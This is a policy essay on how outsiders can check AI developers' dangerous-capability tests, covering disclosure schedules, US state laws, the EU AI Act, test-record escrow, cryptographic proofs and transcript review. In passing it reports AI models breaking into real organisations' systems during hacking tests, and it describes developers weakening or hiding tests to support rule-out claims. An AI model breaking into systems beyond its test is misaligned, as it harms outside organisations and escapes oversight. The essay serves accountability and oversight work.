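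Academic researchers have fewer secrets to protect, but they disclose little too. Of the 3,052 full-text papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check, 36 (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model. Papers disclosed prompting strategy most often, at 71.9%. Only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation, and of those on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. The share disclosing everything rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026, but none of the 705 education papers did so. Most of these researchers had no capability threshold to avoid, so habit probably explains much of the missing information, and a checklist is an easy way to address that.

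### Avoiding boilerplate

A compulsory checklist could easily lengthen disclosures without adding information, because companies' lawyers would settle on safe phrases and repeat them for every model. Some companies already write this way. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar risks was one sentence saying it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors.

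The best way to prevent vague disclosures is to ask questions that a developer cannot answer with a stock phrase. McCaslin and colleagues removed vague questions from their standard for this reason. They would ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test. Similarly, the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is almost uninformative unless the developer also gives the type of data and the training method.

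A checker can also pick one or two entries and ask for the records behind them, which makes it risky for the developer to invent figures. She should vary her choice, because developers will learn to polish whatever she always checks. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming, and recommends flexible templates. A short free-text field on what the testers would have tried with another month might produce the most revealing answer, though that answer would be impossible to grade.

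### Who should see what

Publishing everything would be a mistake. The prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a dataset for training a model in virology would help them more. Developers also have a legitimate interest in not giving competitors a scaffold that took months to build.

The AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Its advice is for anyone who tests models, including outsiders who report to the developer. When the developer is disclosing, it makes more sense to divide the trusted bodies into regulators and vetted reviewers, who are outside experts that have passed security checks and signed confidentiality agreements. In the table below, each audience also receives everything in the columns to its left.

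| Items | Public | Regulator | Vetted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Versions tested and safeguards active | Differences from the released model, and a description of bypass attempts | The bypass methods themselves |
| Prompts, scaffold and tools | General description | How the testers developed them | Full text and code |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the developer did any, and on what kind of data | Source and amount of data, and training method | The dataset |
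| Attempts, ceilings, staff hours and refusals | Totals for each test | Figures for each task | The logs behind the figures |
| Variants and their results | Number tried, with the reported score and the highest | Every variant with its score | The settings needed to repeat each one |

The reviewer sees more than the regulator because most regulators have few people who could read the code, and storing it at the regulator would give thieves another place to steal it from. A regulator with a strong technical staff could also do the reviewer's job.

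A developer's claim of trade secrecy should be judged separately for each item. The claim is strong for a scaffold's code or a costly dataset, but weak for a token cap, a count of refusals or a total of staff hours, because a competitor could do little with these numbers. Reviewers can use the same numbers to detect some of the most common kinds of weak elicitation. A developer that withholds them on commercial grounds is probably protecting its reputation.

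A similar distinction applies to details that could help attackers. An attacker gains a great deal from a working jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but very little from learning that the testers tried 47 of them. Results under each variant are harder to decide on, because a public statement that one kind of scaffold added 20 points on a biology test would show attackers where to put their effort. The public column therefore gives the highest score but not the method used to get it.

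STREAM allows third-party attestation for anything the developer withholds. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. Graders then treat the missing item as disclosed. Reed and colleagues propose the same arrangement specifically for elicitation, with the third party checking that the developer followed good practice and saying so publicly.

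Attestation deals with both secrecy and misuse, but readers have to trust a third party that has seen material they have not. That trust is easier to justify if the statement lists what the third party examined, how long it spent on the work and what it could not see. The statement should also disclose any payment from the developer. The third party must be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, but Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve company frameworks zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A regulator that accepts attestations should therefore insist on receiving them directly from the third party, before the developer can edit them.

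## Using the law to obtain the disclosure

A regulator can require an attestation, or anything else in the disclosure schedule, only if the law gives it the power. Laws on advanced AI can require a developer to publish a testing policy, to follow that policy, or to test well. A developer can publish and follow a vague policy while doing very little, so only a duty to test well makes weak elicitation unlawful in itself.

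California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a policy and follow it. The European Union also requires them to test well, and its regulator can demand to know how they tested. The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, the law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is how it sets capability thresholds and assesses whether a model reaches them, but elicitation is not among the ten.

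When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. The Act does not specify how detailed these summaries must be, and it only encourages companies to match industry best practice. A sentence stating that the model scored below the threshold on a set of biology tests might be enough to comply.

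SB 53 lets the company redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger public safety. The company must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the Act gives no state agency a right to read it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, but these can also be brief. The Act itself therefore gives nobody the power to demand prompts, token caps or transcripts.

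The state can still act on some poor answers, because the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. But many promises in these frameworks are worded too loosely for a company to break them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes companies' promises about outside testing. Anthropic commits to evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI to working with third parties "when available and feasible".

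A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a framework committed the company to 100 attempts per task and the logs showed only 10, the attorney general would have a strong case. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also drop a demanding promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a rule-out claim could be such a statement. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that failed to notice a broken tool would probably be exempt. A developer that knew a stronger setup had scored above the threshold but reported only the weaker result would find it much harder to use this defence. Many cases would fall between these two, and the Act sets no standard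 of elicitation for a court to apply.

To prove any of this, the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company, and staff could provide some of it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report to the attorney general a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection could cover a tester who knew that the published account of the tests was false, but it might not cover one who merely thought the token budget was too small.

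The attorney general can also investigate under powers outside SB 53. In September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about incidents involving its models, including one in which the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general could probably also subpoena test records if he suspected that a rule-out claim was misleading, but this power is for investigating particular suspicions rather than checking every model.

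California may tighten its AI rules. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a new bill that aims to slow AI development and manage its risks better. The bill would help outsiders check elicitation only if it gave someone a right to the test records or set a standard for the tests.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the earlier version would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version has no such provision.

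The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. Those two words, which California's law lacks, might give New York grounds to reject an empty paragraph about testing. The developer still only has to publish summaries of its actual assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

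The main difference is that New York can add to its requirements without a new law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and it may consider further reporting requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to require the disclosure schedule for every rule-out claim. A developer that then sent an incomplete schedule would risk a penalty for failing to submit a compliant document. Until the office writes such a rule, it has no clearer right to elicitation details than California does.

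Developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with the office, but the Act requires only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could complete it without mentioning any tests.

A detailed rule on elicitation would need technical staff, and New York is still hiring. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit is recruiting.

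### What an Illinois audit covers

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that early proposals in California would have required outside audits, but SB 53 left them out. Illinois included the requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the annual audit a notable difference from the other two states' laws. The first audits are due in 2028.

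The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits what the auditor has to judge. It requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, to summarise its risk assessments, and not to mislead the public about them. It does not require the developer to elicit capabilities well.

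An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant even though its elicitation was weak. The table shows three invented developers that ran the same poor test, with one plain scaffold, no fine-tuning and 10 attempts per task.

| What the framework promises | What the developer published | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate testing" before release | A short, accurate summary | Compliant |
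| Fine-tuning and 100 attempts per task | A short, accurate summary | Material deviation from the framework |
| "Appropriate testing" before release | A claim to have tried every known method of elicitation | Possible misleading statement |

An auditor could read the section more broadly and argue that a token test does not count as assessing a threshold, since a developer has to implement its framework as well as publish it. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates industry best practices, so if it adopts a demanding testing standard, she can check the developer's tests against that standard. But the section only requires the developer to describe its approach, which could be very modest. The broad reading would probably succeed only against a test so poor that nobody could call it an assessment.

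*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider audit, in which auditors would check a company's practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Such an auditor could criticise the first developer in the table for running 10 attempts when its competitors run hundreds. In Illinois she could include that criticism in her report, but it would not by itself show that the developer had broken the law.

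The same limit affects which records she can see. The developer must give her all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. She needs the logs to check whether the developer made the 100 attempts per task it promised in its framework, but if it promised only appropriate testing, it can argue that she doesn't need them. She could reply that she must see the logs to know whether the published summary is accurate, which seems a good argument. The developer may still make her read sensitive material on its premises and forbid her to copy it.

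State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted version of her report and sends that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, so officials can at least learn whether she examined any transcripts. An unfavourable report carries no automatic fine, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer violated its framework, which carries the same maximum penalties as in New York.

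### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document their adversarial testing. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. A developer that used methods well behind the state of the art could therefore break the law even if it followed its own policy exactly.

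Developers must also keep technical documentation, including a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for any further information it needs to check compliance. It could use this power to obtain the number of attempts, the token caps and the results from abandoned setups. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

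Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Its testers could then try a better scaffold or a larger budget and see whether the score rises. None of the three state laws gives an official the right to do this.

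The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail on how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and to match the abilities of realistic attackers. For each model, they send the AI Office a report that describes how they elicited its capabilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are far too few to show how often a model refused or ran out of tokens, but the AI Office can ask for more.

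As Charnock and colleagues note, the Code also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Exceptions apply, for example, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. These evaluators test the model rather than audit the developer's work, so they may never see the developer's logs. If they obtained a score well above the developer's, it would still be strong evidence that the developer's elicitation was weak.

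Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission can send it the same demands for information. It may be harder to prove that such a company tested badly, because it has not accepted the Code's more specific standard. Even for signatories, experts may disagree about what counts as the state of the art in a field where methods change within months.

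The EU's sanctions are also much heavier. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But most of what the AI Office learns will remain confidential, so the public may not know how hard anyone tried to make a model fail, even if it knows that the model passed.

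### US federal practice

A June 2026 executive order provided for developers to voluntarily give the federal government access to their models before release. Because this access is voluntary, the testing framework that depends on it cannot compel a company to explain its elicitation. Government testers with access to a model but not to the developer's records can try their own methods and compare scores, but they will not learn how many setups the developer tried unless it agrees to tell them.

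Congress has competing bills on what powers evaluators should have. An outside checker should look in each bill for a right to obtain the developer's test records, a right to run further tests, and a penalty for incomplete answers. If evaluators had access only to the model, they would have to infer the developer's effort from their own results. They also need the right to run tests because they can't check from documents alone whether a better method raises the score.

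Federal action could also weaken the states' laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore limit what a developer has to publish under SB 53. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own Act only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

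In December 2025, another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, so developers must follow them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the developer must disclose | To whom | Duty | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments | The public; summaries on internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services | Publish a policy and follow it | $1 million per violation |
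| New York, RAISE Act | A detailed framework, and similar summaries; the state may add more by rule | The public; summaries on internal use go to the Department of Financial Services | Publish a policy and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and summaries, plus the materials an auditor reasonably needs | The public and the auditor; state officials get a redacted audit report | Publish a policy, follow it and undergo an audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
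| EU AI Act | Evaluation methods and results, plus any further information needed to check compliance | The AI Office | Test to the state of the art; signatories to the Code also publish and follow a policy | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | None | None under the order |

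## Preserving the test records in escrow

A legal right to see test records is useless if the developer no longer has them. A developer may test several versions of a model before release and delete all but the last. Engineers keep editing the scaffold, so the code that produced a score in March may no longer exist in June. Records of failed and abandoned attempts are especially easy to lose because nobody needs them for the published report, although they show how widely the testers searched. If the developer reconstructs its records after someone questions its claim, an outsider cannot tell what it changed.

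The developer can avoid these problems by locking the records against changes while the tests run and placing them in escrow with a third party, who releases them only on agreed conditions. Businesses have long used escrow for software. A supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

### What to deposit

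| Deposit | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the model's weights, or a sealed copy | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
| Scaffold code and tools | What the model had to work with |
| Prompts and tasks | What the testers asked for, and whether they dropped any tasks |
| Grader, the program or instructions for scoring | Whether the failures were real |
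| Random seeds, with the hardware and software versions | How closely a new run should match the old one |
| All transcripts, including those of interrupted attempts | Why the model failed |
| A register of every run | How many setups the testers tried and abandoned |
| Compute logs | Whether the register is complete |

Rerunning a model with the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) may not produce the same transcript. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that a model's usual arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software, the number of requests the chip handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. One changed token can then change all the later ones. Lost transcripts are therefore hard to recreate, even with every other item in the table.

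The register is the easiest record to falsify, because the developer only has to leave something out. The software that launches each attempt should therefore record the time, the model's fingerprint, the setup and the task before the attempt starts, and add the result afterwards. An attempt abandoned halfway will then still leave an unfinished entry.

Drug regulation shows why a complete list of tests matters. The US Food and Drug Administration receives data on individual patients from drug companies, and its statisticians do their own analysis. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the articles in medical journals. According to the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency had found that only 51% did. Many of the unsuccessful trials were never published, and Turner's team could find them only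 because the agency had a list. A developer making a rule-out claim has the opposite incentive, since it gains if the records of successful runs are lost.

### How the deposit works

The developer first computes a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string whatever the file's size (64 characters with the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of a transcript gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The fingerprint of the weights is also a hash. A hash reveals almost nothing about a long file, but an outsider could identify a short record, such as a single score, by hashing every possible score and comparing the results. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each short record before hashing it.

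Next, a timestamping service, which never sees the file's contents, signs the hash together with the date and time. The signature proves that the file existed by then, but not that the developer timestamped every file. That is another reason to make the register entry before anyone knows the result.

The hashes then go into an append-only log, which lets the developer add entries but exposes any later change. Each entry depends on the one before it:

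h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting entry. If the developer deleted record 212 from a log of 900, every entry from 212 onwards would change. The developer could still rebuild the log from that point, so it has to send the latest entry to an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. Once the outsider has h_900, the developer cannot produce a different history that ends in the same entry.

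The hashes can be public, but someone has to store the files. A commercial escrow agent has experience with storage and disputes over release, but probably couldn't tell whether a set of AI test records was complete. A government testing institute could, though companies may fear that it would share the files with other agencies. The agent could store encrypted files while the institute keeps the key, so a thief would have to break into both to read the files.

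Software customers have sometimes opened a deposit and found missing files or code that would not compile. Escrow agents therefore offer to build the program from the deposit in advance. The holder of AI test records should likewise check the deposit by launching a few test attempts using only the deposited files.

The conditions for release should be facts that the holder can verify, such as a written request from a regulator, a serious incident involving a capability the developer had ruled out, or a score above the threshold by an outside team. People would argue at length over a condition such as "reasonable concern". The holder should also release a random sample every year, so that developers expect someone to examine their records. The files would go to vetted reviewers, who could search the transcripts for errors. The holder should notify the developer of a release, but the developer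 should not be able to veto it.

Financial auditing is a useful precedent for how long to keep the files. Auditors of US public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. Once the file is closed, they may add documents if they record the date and the reason, but they may not remove any. Congress tightened the law on destroying audit records after Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, shredded documents as an investigation approached. For AI tests, a reasonable minimum would be to keep the records for as long as the developer offers the model, plus seven years. If the developer has released the weights, people can use the model indefinitely, so the rule would need a fixed period instead.

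### Checking the register against metered compute

A complete register should account for all the computing time the tests used. Suppose a developer bases a rule-out claim on the 5,700 hacking attempts calculated earlier for 20 simulated networks. The holder runs a few of the deposited attempts and finds that each takes about four processor-hours (four hours on one AI chip). The developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, which meters the testers' account.

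| Record | Attempts | Processor-hours per attempt | Total processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register: practice tasks | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Register: final test | 5,700 | 4 | 22,800 |
| Register: crashed attempts | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Register: grading | – | – | 900 |
| Total in the register | 7,000 | – | 28,000 |
| Cloud provider's meter | – | – | 36,000 |
| Difference | – | – | 8,000 |

The missing 8,000 hours would be enough for 2,000 more attempts, or 100 on each network. Even if the register's total were 5% too low, 6,600 hours would still be missing, enough for roughly 1,600 attempts.

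Suppose the daily readings also show that most of the extra use came in the three days before the final test. The checker can then ask what the account was used for on those days. Another team may have borrowed it, and if so, that team should be able to show its own jobs. Or the testers may have tried a stronger scaffold, watched the model break into several networks, and gone back to the weaker one. She can't tell from the meter which explanation is right. If the developer now produces transcripts for the missing hours, she should be suspicious of them, because the log from that time has no entries for them.

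This check is much harder if the model also runs on machines outside the metered account. A company with 100,000 chips gets through 8,000 processor-hours in about five minutes, so a secret series of tests would not be noticeable in its total compute use. The metering therefore has to cover every machine that loads the weights and record what each one did with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to records of how a company allocates its compute, which would help them find unmetered machines.

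A developer that owns its data centre also controls the meter that measures its usage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, discusses sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption from outside its computer systems. Their readings are noisy and coarse, so they might confirm that a large training run took place but would probably miss 2,000 hacking attempts.

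### Hardware that attests to a test

A hash proves that a record has not changed since the deposit, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, a developer could test a weak model and record the hash of a stronger one. Trusted hardware could prevent this. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement identifying the software in the enclave.

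*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI tests. The enclave starts from published software and produces an attestation to prove that it did. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in her test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. After running the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and publishes it in a public log.

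The team's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the graphics processor. The paper reports a 21.7-fold increase, but that figure matches its price for a conventional processor without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, a hacking attempt that used 50 million tokens would take more than 300 days.

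To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues stored its weights at lower precision. This version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the graphics processor. The two also differed in how much text they could handle at once, so the lower precision may not explain the whole drop. This is a serious problem for a rule-out claim, because the enclave would certify a score that is too low.

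Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times, but note that such enclaves could not yet span several processors, as large models require. A year later, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described the technology as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

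Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the enclave hardware. Repeating the test on several makers' hardware reduces dependence on any one maker, but one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model. Enclaves also give limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which matters when the developer under examination owns the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes publishing test results with such a proof and a hash of the model's weights. Anyone could then confirm that the results came from that model without having to trust a chip maker.

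*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the test data. This order is meant to stop the developer from training its model to do well on known questions, but it would also stop the developer from training the model to fail them. The paper reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These are sums of separate measurements on synthetic inputs, not times for complete proofs of real models.

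Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. It proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, but most rule-out claims from leading companies concern models with secret weights.

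Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Solberg reports that FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

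| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | The model's score on 512 tokens of text | 131 seconds, estimated from parts |
| Solberg's Sable | About 32 billion | A whole reply, in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | About 400 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token window | 70 to 95 times the computing time |

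All three systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which may behave differently from the original. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. Those scores are reassuring for short questions, but small differences could add up over a long hacking attempt.

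Song proposes a proof that works on the model exactly as the company runs it and checks random samples of the calculation. With his default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Those settings may be strict enough for his purpose, which is to catch companies that secretly use a cheaper model to save money. They are too loose for a test of dangerous capabilities, where changing a few tokens could turn a success into a failure.

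Proving every attempt would also be expensive. At Sable's price per token, proving a 50-million-token attempt would cost about $780, while AISI's attempts capped at that length cost about $10 on average to run. Proving all 5,700 attempts would cost about $4.5 million. These figures are optimistic because proofs cost more per token as the text gets longer. Nobody has shown that Sable can handle the long contexts that hacking attempts often need.

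An auditor could save most of this money by waiting until the developer has deposited its hashes and then choosing 100 attempts at random for proof. This would cost about $78,000 and, if 5% of the transcripts were false, would give her a 99% chance of catching at least one.

Other methods need much less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only a sample. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity that lets a checker detect a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker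 needs the weights to use the fingerprint, so the method would work well with a sealed copy in escrow. This is probably currently the most practical technical aid for large secret models.

### What escrow cannot fix

Even a perfect log shows only what the testers ran, so a developer can log its tests perfectly and still have elicited the model's capabilities poorly. Proofs have the same limitation. If a tool was broken during testing, a valid proof would confirm only that the model failed with that tool.

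A developer can also be selective about what it deposits. Staff might try their most promising ideas before the register opens, or on a contractor's machines. Compute logs make this harder to hide, but only on the machines they cover. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

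Keeping a copy of the weights in escrow would also give thieves another target. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft among the main risks of giving outsiders remote access. The theft of a helpful-only version would be even worse than the theft of the released model.

Holding only a hash avoids this risk, but a hash can't be used to check the model if the developer deletes the weights. A reasonable compromise is to leave a sealed copy on the developer's premises and check regularly that it still exists. On the day of the deposit, the holder visits and computes several hashes of the file, each time adding a different secret random number. Every year the holder reveals one of the numbers and asks for the matching hash, which the developer can compute only if it still has the file.

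No developer or government has publicly announced an escrow that covers all these records. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it holds them itself, and the promise does not cover scaffolds, transcripts or run registers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to deposit test records with an independent party. Hashing and timestamping the records costs almost nothing, so a developer could start doing both for its next model and add an outside holder later.

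## Reviewing the developer's methods and transcripts

An outsider can learn a lot from a developer's test records without running the model. In a methodology review, an expert studies how the developer ran its tests, reads some of the transcripts and judges whether the work supports the developer's claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says such reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change its tests. Reviewers need to understand both model testing and the dangerous field being tested, such as virology or hacking.

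### Comparing the tests with good practice

The reviewer first checks whether each test measures the dangerous skill, because better elicitation can't fix a test that measures the wrong one. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that hacking puzzles may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real system. Questions about pathogens may likewise measure general knowledge of microbiology.

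She then lists the methods that have raised scores on similar models and marks the ones the developer used. At present the list would include several scaffolds, budgets of tens of millions of tokens, many attempts per task, a helpful-only version of the model, and fine-tuning on data close to the task. She asks the developer why it left out each of the others. Some reasons are good, such as skipping fine-tuning because attackers will have no way to retrain the model, in which case it matters little. Running out of time may be the true reason, but it still leaves the evidence incomplete.

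This list goes out of date within months. Reviewers can fairly judge the developer's diligence by the methods people knew when it ran the tests, but the rule-out claim has to hold against current methods because attackers will use them. A claim based on careful work in March may therefore no longer hold in September.

### Reading the failed transcripts

Some failures are spurious, meaning the model failed because of the test setup and not because it lacked the ability. The reviewer can often recognise these failures in the transcripts.

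| What the reviewer sees | Likely cause | What she asks for |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool error again and again | A broken tool | A count of attempts with that error |
| A refusal, or a vague answer that avoids the dangerous part | Safeguards or leftover safety training | A helpful-only result on the same task |
| The model stops with most of its tokens unspent | A scaffold that lets it give up | Attempts in which the scaffold tells it to continue |
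| The text breaks off in the middle of a step | An exhausted budget | A result with a higher cap |
| The grader rejects a correct answer | A faulty answer key or scoring program | New scores for every attempt |
| The model works hard at the wrong task | An unclear prompt | Attempts with a clearer prompt |

Whether a failure is spurious can depend on the claim. If the claim assumes an attacker with 50 million tokens per attempt, running out of tokens at 10 million is a spurious failure, but running out at 50 million is a real one. If the model gives up early, the failure is spurious under almost any claim, because a real attacker would tell it to continue.

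Nobody can read every word of an attempt that used 50 million tokens. The reviewer can read the beginning, the end and the tool errors, and have another model search the rest. But automated searches can miss things, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. A misconfiguration had connected some of the company's hacking tests to the open internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August while assembling files to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

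Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic had misunderstood its own test environment, and its first search had missed some relevant files. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose which transcripts to search. She should also read a random sample herself, because a search finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to look for.

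### How many transcripts to read

If a fraction f of the failures are spurious and the reviewer reads n failed transcripts chosen at random, the probability that she reads at least one spurious failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 5% and n is 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

| Share of failures that are spurious | Chance that 60 transcripts include one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
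| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

The EU's Code of Practice requires a minimum of five samples from each evaluation. If 5% of failures were spurious, five samples would include at least one spurious failure only 23% of the time, even if all five were failures.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every spurious failure she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 transcripts falls from 95% to 78%. The calculation is also invalid if the developer picks the transcripts, so she must draw the sample herself from the full register, including interrupted attempts.

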